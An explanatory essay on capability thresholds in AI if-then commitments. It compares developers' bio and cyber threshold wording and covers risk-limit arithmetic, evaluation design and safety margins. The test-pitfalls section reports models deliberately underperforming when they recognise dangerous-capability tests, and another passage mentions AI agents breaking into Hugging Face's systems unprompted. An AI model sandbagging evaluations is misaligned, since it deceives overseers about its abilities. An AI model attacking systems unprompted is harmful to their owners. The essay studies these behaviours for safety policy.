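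The payoffs explain most of this. With a known threshold of 150, a fair share is 15 chips, which costs €6. If the other nine players each give 15, a player who gives 14 saves €1 but makes everyone, including themselves, lose €15. With an unknown threshold, once the group has contributed 100 chips, each further chip lowers the chance of the loss by only one percentage point. That reduction is worth €0.15 to each player, and each player also receives €0.05 for every chip contributed. An extra chip is therefore worth €2 to the group but only €0.20 to the player who spends €1 on it, so each player does better by leaving further contributions to the others, even though everyone would be better off if they all contributed more.

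Uncertainty about the size of the loss did not have this effect. Even the smallest possible loss, €10, was more than the €6 cost of a fair share, so contributing was still worthwhile. By analogy, developers and governments might be able to cooperate without agreeing on exactly how bad an AI catastrophe would be. But participants in the experiment knew there would be some loss, while some people doubt this about AI.

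The threshold does not have to be known exactly. Barrett and Dannenberg's *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points* reports a later experiment in which behaviour depended strongly on whether uncertainty about the threshold was above or below a theoretical dividing line. Theory predicts cooperation below the line and failure above it. With the payoffs of the 2012 game, the dividing line would be a range of about 16 chips. If the threshold lay within a narrower range, each extra chip would reduce the buyer's own expected loss by enough to cover its €1 price.

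Another experiment, *Coordination under threshold uncertainty in a public goods game*, found that uncertainty did the most damage when players did not know the probabilities of different thresholds. This is probably closer to the situation with AI, where nobody has a well-founded probability distribution for the level of ability at which a catastrophe becomes likely. But groups facing an uncertain threshold still cooperate more than groups facing no threshold at all, according to earlier research summarised in the introduction to *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*.

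These results support agreeing on a threshold, because a clear line lets each party see the consequences of its own failure. They also give reason to avoid vague wording. If a commitment applies when a model gives "substantial" help to an attacker, each developer can decide that its own model falls just short, and its competitors cannot tell whether it has broken its promise or interpreted the word differently. Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, likewise argue that disagreement over where a threshold lies, or whether a model has crossed it, can block coordinated action on AI, as it has in climate negotiations.

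In the game, however, missing the threshold automatically cost every player money. The capability threshold in an if-then commitment is a line that people have chosen, and agreeing on it does not reveal where the real danger begins. A developer that crosses it without responding may lose nothing.

Climate negotiations have run into this problem. Governments recognised a limit of 2°C in the 2009 Copenhagen Accord, but Barrett and Dannenberg note that the governments' voluntary pledges virtually guaranteed that they would miss it. They recommend consequences that do not depend on fear of the catastrophe. The Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, did this by restricting trade with countries that did not take part. An agreed AI threshold would probably need something similar, such as a legal penalty or the loss of customers, to produce the cooperation seen in laboratory experiments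 with a known threshold.

### Proposals for automatic triggers

In 2024, two groups of scientists proposed that governments prepare conditional policies for AI. The bolder proposal was *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* by Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2023), published in *Science* in May 2024. Its 25 authors wanted policies that would take effect automatically when AI reached certain capability milestones. Requirements would be strict if AI advanced quickly and would relax if progress slowed. They thought this could be politically feasible even while people disagreed about how soon powerful AI would arrive.

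For exceptionally capable models, Bengio and colleagues wanted governments to be ready to license development, restrict the models' autonomy in important roles, halt development and deployment until adequate protections were ready, and demand security that could withstand state-backed hackers. They named several dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computer systems and copying themselves without human help, but did not say how much of each would trigger a response. They said that decisions that rely on a model being below a threshold need large safety margins, because tests can show that a model has a dangerous ability but cannot reliably show that it lacks one.

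Until regulation was complete, they wanted the major companies to publish detailed if-then commitments and submit them to independent scrutiny. Regulators could then use the best commitments to help set standards for everyone, much as Karnofsky proposed a few months later.

The second group, Bommasani, Arora and colleagues, was more cautious. They wrote *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* in September 2024, after a dispute over SB 1047, a Californian AI safety bill that never became law. They argued that governments should meet a high standard of evidence before adopting policies that commit them heavily. For example, they saw no solid evidence for the training compute thresholds that existing policies used to decide which models to cover.

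Even so, they called for a "blueprint" that would match possible conditions, such as a particular capability or a demonstrated harm, with candidate policy responses. Like Karnofsky, they thought people could make progress on the right response without agreeing on how likely the conditions were. The two camps' proposals shared an author, Dawn Song, a computer scientist at Berkeley.

However, the blueprint would be weaker than an automatic trigger, because a government with a list of candidate responses can still decide to do nothing when the condition arises. That same freedom causes the trouble in Kydland and Prescott's flood example. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) also criticises the group's four milestones, which include the blueprint, as easy to agree with but too vague to work with. If the condition is a demonstrated harm, the response comes only after someone has been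 hurt. As Transformer points out, the aim is to never have real-world evidence of an AI catastrophe. A test that shows a dangerous ability can provide evidence earlier.

Neither proposal settled who should write the triggers. Transformer describes three options: companies could make voluntary commitments, governments could require companies to write and keep their own, or governments could write the commitments themselves. It prefers the second, the approach taken in SB 1047, because it thinks that companies under competitive pressure will ignore voluntary promises and that nobody yet knows enough to set particular thresholds in law. It also warns against waiting until a model crosses a threshold to start on legislation, since passing a law could take another two years.

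### Which risks suit the method

Karnofsky thinks if-then commitments work best for AI risks where prevention is feasible and important, as with a small number of separate catastrophes. He considers them a poor fit for harms that build up over many smaller incidents, because these may be too hard to anticipate and people may handle them better by noticing problems and reacting.

If AI helps criminals commit thousands of small online frauds, some people will lose money, but banks and police can study the early cases and adjust their defences. An engineered pandemic could kill millions of people the first time it happens, so there may be no chance to learn from early cases. However, the capability behind it may grow gradually, with a model's knowledge of biology improving a little with each release. Thresholds are most useful when a capability grows gradually but the harm would come all at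 once, because people can watch the capability grow before anyone uses it to cause a disaster.

The method also requires people to guess which abilities will be dangerous. Karnofsky accepts that the most important risks may be ones nobody has thought of. He thinks commitments could still help with some of these, since protecting model weights from theft, for example, is useful against many threats. But a company that prepares only for biological weapons could follow its whole policy and still miss another danger.

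He also doesn't expect tests to ever completely rule out a dangerous ability. People who think the risk is huge and imminent may therefore find any workable threshold too lax. Others doubt that anyone can usefully weigh the pros and cons of a new technology in advance, and may find the same threshold too strict. The compromise appeals mainly to people between these positions, who disagree about timing but accept that tests can give useful evidence and that some abilities would justify a costly response.

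Finally, Karnofsky does not expect voluntary commitments to stop companies from pursuing large commercial opportunities. As powerful models become cheaper to build, more companies will be able to build them, and some will have made no commitments. Careful developers could then fall behind careless ones, so he suggests that early commitments include escape clauses. In the long run, he thinks the method needs regulation, and probably international coordination, that holds developers to stricter rules than they would choose.

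## Writing a threshold that can be checked

Two honest testers could examine the same AI model and disagree about whether it would help terrorists make a biological weapon, because that description leaves open which terrorists, how much help and what kind of weapon. Turning this concern into a threshold means stating who would use the model, what they would start with, what they would achieve, how often they would succeed and how well they would have done without the model.

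### The parts of a threshold

Karnofsky's example in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) describes a college-educated attacker with perhaps $50,000, six months and no relevant expertise. The attacker seeks a catastrophic chemical or biological weapon and has a chance of success above 10%. The example also includes a comparison group without the model.

Changing any of these terms moves the line.

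| New wording | When a model would reach the threshold | Why |
|---|---|---|
| The attacker has a biology degree | Usually sooner | The model has less to teach |
| The attacker never went to college | Later | The model has more to teach |
| The attacker has $500,000 and two years | Usually sooner | The attacker can repeat failed steps |
| The weapon only has to be able to kill ten people | Sooner | Easier weapons count |
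| The chance of success only has to exceed 1% | Sooner | Less reliable advice is enough |
| The comparison group has last year's best AI model | Later | Help that people already had no longer counts |

"Usually" is there because a biology graduate, or someone with more money, might also do better without the model. If the threshold requires a large gap between people with the model and people without it, specifying such people could even mean the threshold is reached later.

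OpenAI's 2023 framework shows how much the attacker's skill matters. Its High level for weapons covered help to anyone with basic training in a relevant field, such as an introductory university biology course, while its Critical level covered help to anyone at all. Karnofsky's attacker, who went to college but may have studied an unrelated subject such as history, falls between the two.

The skill requirement also affects the number of potential attackers. Karnofsky cites an estimate given to the US Congress that about 30,000 people could assemble any influenza virus whose genome is public, though he notes that others might give a lower figure. A model that let most college graduates do the same would increase that number many times over.

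Karnofsky leaves the meaning of "catastrophic" open but mentions COVID-19, which caused an estimated 7 to 13 million excess deaths, as a reference point. Whatever the level of damage, he would base the test on one of the easiest weapons that could cause it. An attacker can choose the easiest weapon, so a test based on a harder one would make the model look safer than it is.

### Which abilities deserve a threshold

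Someone could write a precise threshold for almost any harm, but most harms would not justify delaying a model. In December 2024, Karnofsky, in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (2024), proposed five criteria for choosing:

1. There is a plausible account of how a model with the ability would add to the risks society already faces.
2. Keeping the risk low could require difficult safeguards, such as ones that take long preparation or new research.
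3. Without those safeguards, the damage could be very high. He looks for a nontrivial chance of a catastrophe costing more than $100 billion, or a substantial chance of one costing more than $10 billion.
4. The description is specific enough to guide a limit evaluation, meaning the hardest test of the ability that researchers could in principle run within a year or so.
5. The ability might appear fairly soon.

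To keep the list short, he mostly considered abilities that some human experts already have and that a model could use through a computer, as a remote worker would. He therefore left out, for example, AI models acting as spies in person.

His six candidates include two for chemical and biological weapons. One is the novice's adviser described above, and the other is a model that could raise several moderately resourced state weapons programs to the level of a well-funded team of top experts in 2023. To test for the second, researchers could give people with the skills typical of second-tier programs safe tasks that normally require top experts, and see whether they can complete them with the model's help. Lawrence Livermore Laboratory set a precedent with the Nth Country Experiment, in which it asked physicists fresh from their PhDs to design a nuclear weapon without classified information.

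He also proposes two cyber thresholds. A model would reach the broader one if it could bring a moderately resourced state's remote hacking up to the standard of the best intelligence services. In the limit evaluation, experts like those in such a state's program would use the model to attack organizations that had agreed to take part, without taking sensitive data, and then explain how they got in. A model would reach the narrower threshold if it could dramatically speed up the discovery of valuable new software vulnerabilities or ways to exploit them. Researchers who already look for vulnerabilities could try the model and see how much their rate of discovery rose.

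Karnofsky is less confident that the cyber candidates meet his damage criterion. The 2017 NotPetya attack caused an estimated $10 billion in damage, but a model that finds vulnerabilities also helps defenders fix them. *Assessing the Risk of AI Enabled Computer Worms*, a report from the Centre for the Governance of AI, finds few published accounts of how AI's cyber abilities would harm society.

Even for weapons, Karnofsky's damage estimates were informal, and he calls the whole list a sketch. He drew on conversations with companies, government institutes and outside experts, and he discloses that he is married to Anthropic's president. The list is most useful for its limit evaluations, because writing one requires deciding what the threshold's words mean. A model that passes one might still be of little use to a real attacker, but there would be no harder practical test to show that. Karnofsky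 thinks developers should then assume a strong possibility that the model has the dangerous ability, and act accordingly.

### How three developers word their thresholds

Karnofsky complained that company thresholds left too much room for interpretation. This ambiguity mattered little while models failed easy tests, but once models pass them, whether a model has crossed a threshold can depend on the meaning of a word like "significantly".

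The table summarizes the wording in three frameworks. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) replaced version 3.3 on 8 July. The OpenAI wording is from version 2 of its framework (April 2025), and Google DeepMind's is from 2025, before it issued version 3.1. The labels for the cyber thresholds follow *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, and the biological rows apply the same distinction. A zero-day exploit attacks a software flaw that the software's maker does not yet know about.

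| Threshold | What a model has to be able to do or cause | Ability or outcome? | Comparison baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, known chemical and biological weapons | Significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds obtain and use potentially catastrophic weapons | Ability | None named |
| Anthropic, novel chemical and biological weapons | Replace the rare specialist a well-resourced team would otherwise need, from design to use | Ability | Best AI models of 2023 |
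| Anthropic, cyber | No threshold | – | – |
| OpenAI, biological and chemical, High | Give novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating known threats | Ability | Tools available in 2021 |
| OpenAI, biological and chemical, Critical | Enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or complete the whole engineering process without people | Ability | None named |
| OpenAI, cyber, High | Remove bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets | Ability | None named |
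| OpenAI, cyber, Critical | Without human help, create zero-day exploits for many well-defended critical systems, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets from a general goal | Ability | None named |
| Google DeepMind, biological (May 2025) | Help an actor with few resources enough to substantially increase their ability to cause mass casualties | Ability, tied to an outcome | Implied by "increase", not named |
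| Google DeepMind, cyber (September 2025) | Give enough uplift in high-impact attacks to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale" | Outcome | A world without generative AI |

None of these thresholds gives a number for the chance of success. They also differ in whether they depend on a model's abilities or on outcomes. Suppose OpenAI and Google DeepMind had identical models that could automate attacks on well-defended companies, but few criminals wanted to carry out such attacks and banks had just improved their defenses. OpenAI's model would have reached its High level, while Google DeepMind could argue that the expected harm was still too small. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* points out that the same ability can meet one company's threshold and not the other's, even though both seem to have roughly the same harm in mind.

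An ability is easier to check than an outcome because testers can observe it directly. To check an outcome, they have to estimate how many attackers there are and how well the targets can defend themselves.

Anthropic has made its biological threshold for novices harder to check and its threshold for novel weapons easier to check. In May 2025, the novice threshold specified a comparison with the online resources of 2023, and attackers with funding and up to a year. The current wording includes neither. The threshold for novel weapons has become more detailed. In February 2026, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) referred to models that could "significantly help" attackers, such as moderately resourced teams with expert support, cause damage far beyond that of COVID-19. By July, footnotes described a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top programs, and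 gave the example of a model replacing expertise that only hundreds of people might have.

That revision also made the threshold looser in one respect and probably stricter in another. A weapon now counts if its consequences could be comparable to those of COVID-19, which is a lower bar than before. But the model has to be able to substitute for a world-leading specialist, which is probably a higher bar than giving significant help. Someone who checked only whether the new wording was clearer would miss these changes.

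The companies agree more closely on help for novices. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include all three developers, surveyed its members' thresholds for *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* and found that they were mostly variations on one. A model reaches this common threshold if, compared with other available resources, it significantly enables people with limited scientific expertise to obtain, produce or deploy biological threats.

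The Forum acknowledges that nobody has agreed on what "significantly" means, so each developer has to use its own judgment. Some members add a useful condition, such as Amazon's requirement that the novice could "reliably" produce and deploy the weapon, which excludes a model that helps someone succeed once by luck. The Forum also cautions that information may not be enough to make the weapon without a laboratory and materials, so it thinks developers should use the common threshold mainly to decide whether to assess a model further or add safeguards.

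### From a limit on harm to a level of ability

One way to choose the missing numbers is to start with how much harm is acceptable. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) recommends that a developer or regulator first set a limit on risk, then map the ways a model could cause harm, and finally work out what level of ability would push the risk over the limit.

For one type of attack, *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* calculates yearly harm as

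expected harm = attempts × chance of success × harm per success.

Suppose that, without a given AI model, criminals attempt a certain kind of cyberattack 100 times a year, succeed 1% of the time, and cause $100 million in damage with each success. The expected harm is 100 × 0.01 × $100 million, or $100 million a year. If a regulator allows the model to add at most $50 million a year, the total can rise to $150 million. With the same number of attempts and the same damage per success, the model reaches that limit when attackers using it succeed 1.5% of the time.

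That line depends on who can use the model and whether it attracts new attackers. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* includes a multiplier for how a model is released, set at 1 when the public can use it through the developer's own service. It is lower for vetted access and can be higher when the weights are published, because people can then copy the model and remove its safeguards. Applying such a multiplier to the added harm in the invented case gives the following results.

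| Situation | Success rate at which the model reaches the limit |
|---|---|
| Public access, still 100 attempts a year | 1.5% |
| Public access, but attempts rise to 120 | 1.25% |
| Public access, but attempts rise to 150 | 1%, so any improvement in success is too much |
| Vetted access cuts the added harm to a fifth | 3.5% |
| Published weights double the added harm | 1.25% |

A success rate of 1.5% would still be hard to measure. A trial would need about 7,700 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that a model raises success from 1% to 1.5%, at the usual 5% significance level. Detecting a rise from 1% to Karnofsky's figure of 10% would take only about 100 people in each group.

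The regulator can avoid this problem by breaking the attack into stages. Suppose attackers have a 50% chance of getting into a company's network, then a 20% chance of taking control of it, a 20% chance of reaching the critical systems unnoticed, and a 50% chance of doing serious damage once there. Multiplying these gives the original 1%. If the model helps only with taking control, raising the chance of success at that stage from 20% to 30% raises the overall chance to 1.5%. A trial with about 300 people in each group could detect the increase at that stage. A model therefore meets the regulator's capability threshold if it raises moderately skilled attackers' success at taking control of a company network from 20% to 30%, compared with the tools they already have.

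*Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, also from the Centre for the Governance of AI, makes this kind of calculation for biological weapons, but works from the capability to the harm. In its scenario, AI raises the share of science and engineering graduates who can synthesize a virus as complex as influenza by ten percentage points, and also helps them plan attacks. The yearly chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker might then rise from 0.15% to 1%, which the report equates with 12,000 additional expected deaths a year, or about $100 billion in harm. These figures imply an average of about 1.4 million deaths per epidemic, and halving that average would halve the expected harm.

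Koessler and colleagues want risk limits to inform capability thresholds but not determine them, mainly because risk estimates are so uncertain. There are few past incidents to learn from, and companies know more about their models while governments know more about potential attackers. A company can also choose assumptions that make its model look safe. Koessler and colleagues suggest asking different people to estimate different stages of an attack, so that nobody can adjust every number to reach the desired answer.

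The scope of a limit also matters, because separate limits add up. US rocket-launch rules used to set separate limits of 30 in a million for explosive debris, toxic release and blast pressure. Regulators later replaced them with one limit of 100 in a million for all three combined, which left the total roughly unchanged. If the regulator in the invented case set a separate $50 million limit for each of ten kinds of cyberattack, it would accept up to $500 million in added harm a year.

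### Total risk and added risk

In the invented case, $100 million of the yearly harm would have happened without the model. The regulator limited only the harm the model added, which researchers call marginal risk. It could instead have limited the total harm, or absolute risk.

Koessler and colleagues usually prefer a limit on added risk when AI worsens an existing danger such as cyberattacks. They would express the increase as an absolute amount rather than a percentage, because a 5% rise in heart attack deaths is far worse than a 5% rise in shark attack deaths.

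A limit on total risk might rule out every model, including harmless ones, because the risk without AI could already exceed it. Across the industries and countries that Koessler and colleagues reviewed, the acceptable yearly chance of an accident killing 1,000 people ranges from one in a million to one in 100 billion. The 0.15% estimate for an epidemic caused by a lone attacker, before any help from AI, is 1,500 times the most lenient of these. The comparison is rough, because those limits apply to particular activities, such as transporting dangerous substances, and the estimate covers every potential attacker worldwide. But it shows why a developer would struggle to promise to keep total risk low.

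A limit on added risk needs a baseline. Suppose 2% of novices could complete a dangerous task with the resources available in 2023, 10% can with AI models anyone can already download, and 12% can with a new model. The new model adds ten percentage points compared with 2023 and two compared with the downloadable models. Its developer can truthfully say that withholding it would make little difference, but novices who use it are still six times as likely to succeed as novices were in 2023.

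If every developer uses the latest models as its baseline, the baseline moves with each release, as with the earlier rule that allowed a 10% increase each time. Koessler and colleagues also warn against including models that competitors are expected to release, since each company could then be reckless partly because it expects the others to be.

A fixed year prevents this drift, but the Frontier Model Forum thinks it may be too inflexible in the long term. If dangerous advice becomes freely available elsewhere, a threshold based on 2023 could require one company to spend heavily on protections that no longer prevent much harm. Reporting both comparisons would help, because governments could see from the fixed one how much more dangerous the world has become, and a developer could see from the current one how much it can achieve by restricting its own model.

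Anthropic has moved away from its earlier commitment to keep the absolute risk from its own models acceptable whatever other companies did. It now argues that if it paused while less careful developers continued, the world could become less safe, so it separates what it will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry. This is a reasonable concern about how to respond, but it doesn't require a looser definition of a dangerous ability, because a model can be over a threshold even when its developer thinks pausing alone would do more harm than good.

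### Precision and surprises

A precise threshold makes it harder for a company to decide, after seeing the results, that the risk was acceptable all along. But it can miss dangers that its writer did not imagine. Karnofsky's broader cyber threshold concerns a model that helps a state's hackers. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems without any state asking them to. A company that used only that threshold could have argued that it did not cover the incident. OpenAI's own Critical threshold applies regardless of who the attacker is, and covers a model that attacks without human help.

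*Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, considers what a model can enable a particular actor, "or, in some cases, itself", to accomplish. Adding the model to the list of possible attackers covers cases where it acts on its own, without making the rest of the threshold vaguer.

Numerical thresholds can need revision too. In February 2026, Anthropic set its threshold for automated AI research at a model that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one. By July, it had replaced this with a threshold that is met if either its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or AI progress has doubled in speed, plausibly in large part because of automation.

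Anthropic explains the doubling with an example. If better algorithms and more computing power normally improve AI each year by as much as a ninefold increase in scale would, a year at double speed would be equivalent to an 81-fold increase (9 × 9). This is much clearer than "dramatic acceleration", but someone still has to decide whether automation caused the change or the company hired more people and bought more computers.

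Anthropic says it cannot yet specify in detail which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold. It prefers to require a strong argument that the model is safe, and acknowledges that developers may disagree about what counts as one. This approach can accommodate unexpected developments, but outsiders cannot tell in advance what result would make Anthropic act.

A developer could keep some of both advantages by writing the threshold in two parts. A broad sentence would name the harm and the ability, and a more exact one would give the attacker, budget, success rate and baseline that currently count as meeting it. Karnofsky does something similar by putting illustrative numbers in footnotes for others to adjust. For this to work, meeting the exact version has to trigger the response without further debate, but a model that is dangerous in some unforeseen way must still be able to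 cross the threshold under the broad sentence. Because the developer would have an interest in reading the broad sentence narrowly, someone outside the company should be able to invoke it.

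## Choosing tests and leaving a margin

A threshold is only useful if someone can tell how close a model is to it. The most conclusive tests are slow and expensive, so developers mostly use quicker ones. They also have to respond to the results while the model is still some way below the threshold.

### What each kind of test can justify

The table lists the tests roughly in order from the cheapest to the most convincing. A good result means the model did well, which is usually bad news for its developer.

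| Test | What a good result justifies | What a poor result justifies |
|---|---|---|
| Question set | Running harder tests | Ruling out the threshold for now, if the real task is clearly harder than the questions |
| Practical tasks | Starting work on safeguards, if the tasks resemble the hard steps of an attack | Doubting that the model could carry out those steps alone, though it might still help a person |
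| Expert red-teaming | Treating the dangerous help that the experts found as real, and checking whether a novice could use it | Limited reassurance, since the experts may have missed something |
| Controlled trial with people | Costly safeguards, if the trial was realistic | Reassurance about people with similar skills, time and equipment |
| Limit evaluation | Acting as if the model has crossed the threshold | The best reassurance available for that model |

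If each question in a set offers four answers, a model that knows nothing will score about 25% by guessing. When OpenAI tested its o3 model on laboratory procedures, it replaced multiple choice with open-ended questions to make the test harder and more realistic, as McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) note in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a proposed standard for reporting test results.

In its first policy, from September 2023, Anthropic planned to test for early signs that a model could copy itself and survive without human help. The model would have to carry out practical tasks, not just describe how to do them, and each task would take a human expert about two to eight hours. A model would pass a task by succeeding at least once in ten attempts, and would reach the trigger level by passing half the tasks. Anthropic accepted one success in ten because it reasoned that a developer could probably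 improve a 10% success rate a great deal. The rule is fairly noisy, because a model with a true success rate of 10% has a 65% chance of passing a task, and one with a rate of 5% has a 40% chance.

Many practical tasks are much easier than a real attack. In *Dangerous Capability Evals*, a talk about Google DeepMind's work, Phuong (2024) said the company's hacking tests used puzzles designed mainly for entertainment and training. She thought none of the company's tests was yet hard enough for a pass to justify radical action.

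A model that fails a task may have nearly succeeded or got nowhere, and Phuong described three ways to tell the difference. Testers can divide the task into steps and predict the model's overall success rate from its success rate on each step. They can also let a person choose the best of several actions the model proposes, or measure the probability the model assigns to a human solution. Combining these methods gives an estimate of how many bits of help the model needs. Choosing the best of eight options supplies up to three bits, because 2³ = 8. If a model needed 40 bits of help last year and needs 25 this year, it has made progress even if it failed both times, and testers can use the trend to estimate when it will succeed.

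In expert red-teaming, specialists question the model freely and follow up on its answers, so they can find abilities that nobody thought to include in a fixed test. But a beginner might not get the same help from the model as a virologist would, and finding out requires a controlled trial.

According to Karnofsky, a test that is easy to run can partly replace a limit evaluation if no model could do well on the limit evaluation without being able to pass that test. Failing it is then evidence that the model is below the threshold. But the test must measure something the model actually needs. A model that cannot recall a procedure from memory fails a closed-book test, for example, but might still do well if an attacker let it search the web.

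Anthropic's first policy allowed testers to work in stages and run the more thorough tests only if the easier ones showed warning signs. This saves money, but each stage may miss some dangerous models. If each of three screening tests catches 95% of dangerous models, and their errors are unrelated, only 86% of dangerous models will reach the final test. The score that triggers further testing should therefore be low in the early stages, since a false alarm only means the developer has to run another test.

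### Righetti's gold-standard trial

Righetti's hypothetical "gold standard" is essentially a limit evaluation for the threshold about helping novices. It is a randomized trial in which non-experts would try to make a relatively harmless virus from start to finish, half with AI mentors and half with only the internet. Each participant would get $50,000, about three months, and access to a secure laboratory set up like one in a garage. On their own, they would have to find and adapt the right procedure, buy the equipment, pass suppliers' identity checks and learn the hands-on skills. Anyone who succeeded would receive a large payment.

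The organizers could make the trial safer by choosing a defective virus that would at worst cause mild, treatable symptoms. An expert could supervise and step in before anything harmful happened. A trusted team working with law enforcement could separately handle the most dangerous steps, such as getting around the screening of DNA orders.

The cost depends heavily on what success rate people would find alarming, and Righetti leaves open whether 5% would be enough or it would take 50%. The table gives the approximate trial size needed for an 80% chance of detecting the model's effect at the usual 5% significance level, if 1% of people using only the internet would succeed.

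| Success rate with the model | People in each group | Total given to participants |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 15 | $1.5 million |
| 10% | 100 | $10 million |
| 5% | 280 | $28 million |

These totals leave out the laboratories, the supervisors and the prizes. The trial could also take years. If the laboratories had room for 20 people at a time, a trial with 200 people would need ten rounds of three months, or two and a half years. By then, the developer would probably have replaced the model.

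If people with the model did much better than those without it, and succeeded often enough to worry experts, the developer would have good reason to adopt very costly protections. If both groups often succeeded, that would be alarming, but restricting the model would not help much because people could succeed without it. If almost nobody succeeded, the developer would have good evidence that the model was not dangerous in the hands of similar novices, although someone with a year to spend might do better.

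People could still argue about who counts as a non-expert or whether the virus was too easy, but they should do so before the trial starts. McCaslin and colleagues encourage this for simpler tests too. In their reporting standard, they ask developers to state which results would show that a model has or lacks a dangerous ability, what evidence would prove their conclusions wrong, whether they wrote this down in advance, and how long reviewers had to interpret the results before release. The standard covers only the quality of the reporting, so a developer could meet it with a poor test, but readers could more easily see what was wrong.

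### How a test can mislead

If a little more effort raises a score a lot, the original elicitation was weak. Scores on most of Google DeepMind's dangerous-capability evaluations rose by about 20% between two versions of its Gemini model released two or three months apart, according to Phuong. Her team then tried to raise the scores and gained roughly another 30% within a few weeks, so better elicitation apparently made more difference than a new model.

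Testers can also unintentionally handicap a model. In the laboratory troubleshooting test that reassured Righetti's imaginary chief executive, the human experts could use tools but the models could not. Righetti acknowledges that models might do much better with web access or further training on similar questions.

Refusals can also make a score too low. A tester can find them by reading the model's answers, or by comparing its score with the score of a version without refusal training. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) required tests on models without safety training, because an attacker might jailbreak the model or steal its weights. At a minimum, Anthropic would train the test version to follow instructions, use tools and refuse less. McCaslin and colleagues warn that some reports include only results from models with safeguards. Readers then can't tell whether the model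 lacks an ability or refuses to use it.

If a model has memorized a test's answers, its score will overstate its ability. Testers can spot memorization when a model scores much higher on published questions than on new ones of the same difficulty, for example 85% against 60%. Anthropic's 2023 policy told testers to replace memorized tasks with new ones of similar difficulty.

The hardest problem to detect is a model recognizing a test and deliberately doing badly. *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) reports that Apollo Research, a company that tests AI models, has observed models doing this on dangerous-capability evaluations. Testers can look for a gap in scores between obviously artificial tests and realistic ones, or between dangerous tasks and harmless tasks that need the same skills. It is also suspicious if scores on dangerous tasks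 fall while the model improves at everything else. But a model that recognizes every version as a test may do equally badly on all of them, in which case the scores would show no gap.

### How far below the threshold to act

Even with a perfect test, a developer needs time to discover that a model has become more dangerous and to build safeguards. Suppose a model's measured ability doubles every *d* months, the developer tests it every *t* months, and safeguards take *L* months to build. In the worst case, the model is just below the trigger level on the day of a test. The developer finds out that the model has passed it only at the next test, *t* months later, and then needs another *L* months to finish the safeguards. By that time, the model's ability has grown by a factor of

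2^((*t* + *L*)/*d*).

To have safeguards ready in time, the developer has to set the trigger level below the threshold by at least the factor by which ability grows during one testing interval plus the time the safeguards take. If tests are three months apart and safeguards take six months, that factor is 2^(9/8), or about 2.2, when ability doubles every eight months, and 2^(9/4), or about 4.8, when it doubles every four.

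For example, a developer might measure ability by the longest task a model can complete, where length is the time a skilled person would need. If the threshold is a 40-hour task, the trigger level should be about 18 hours with the slower growth and about 8 hours with the faster growth. The next table shows how the factor changes with other plans.

| Plan | Doubling every 12 months | Every 8 months | Every 4 months |
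|---|---|---|---|
| Test every 3 months, build safeguards in 6 | 1.7 | 2.2 | 4.8 |
| Test every 6 months, build safeguards in 6 | 2.0 | 2.8 | 8.0 |
| Test every 3 months, build safeguards in 12 | 2.4 | 3.7 | 13.5 |
| Test every 3 months, pause while building safeguards | 1.2 | 1.3 | 1.7 |

The last row shows how much a pause helps. If the model stops improving once it reaches the trigger level, the margin only has to cover the time between tests. But pausing training does not stop users from finding better ways to use a model that is already on the market.

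The formula requires a measure that grows exponentially at a known, steady rate, which researchers have tried to estimate for cyber tasks. Test scores often don't grow this way, since a score of 60% cannot double. If a score rises by *g* points a month, the trigger level has to be *g*(*t* + *L*) points below the threshold. The formula also fails if a new model brings a sudden jump in ability, because the increase between tests then depends on the size of the jump, not the number of months.

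It also assumes that the test is accurate and that the developer knows how long safeguards will take. If better elicitation would have raised the measured ability by 30%, the factors of 2.2 and 4.8 become about 2.8 and 6.2. A developer that isn't sure how fast ability is growing should therefore plan for a fast doubling time, although a larger margin means paying for more safeguards before anyone needs them.

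### The margins that developers chose

Anthropic and Google DeepMind included margins in their first policies, but mostly measured them in effective compute, which counts better training methods as extra computing power. For example, a model trained with twice the computing power and methods that are twice as efficient has four times the effective compute.

| Policy | When the developer tests | Safety margin |
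|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, September 2023 | After every fourfold increase in effective compute, and every three months | A target of six times in effective compute |
| Google DeepMind, May 2024 | A target of every sixfold increase, and every three months of fine-tuning | Six times in effective compute, or three months of fine-tuning |
| Anthropic, May 2025 | After a fourfold increase, or six months of improvements in fine-tuning and elicitation | No fixed size in the assessment procedure |
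| Google DeepMind, April 2026 | Before a new frontier model's first external release, and again after important improvements | Adjustable alert thresholds |

In the worst case under Anthropic's 2023 policy, a model just below the trigger level could grow fourfold before the next test, leaving a factor of only 6/4, or 1.5, before it reached the threshold. At ninefold yearly growth, the example rate in Anthropic's July 2026 policy, that margin would last about two months. At that rate, the three-monthly tests would normally catch the model before it had grown fourfold, but it could grow that much in far less time during a single large training run.

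Two months would not be enough to build safeguards that take six, but Anthropic would pause training if the safeguards for storing the model weren't ready, so the margin mainly had to last while the company ran its tests. If a closer look showed that a test had been too cautious, Anthropic could write a new one, but it had to update its policy before resuming training. If a model had already crossed the threshold, the company would lock down the weights, and its leaders would decide whether to delete them.

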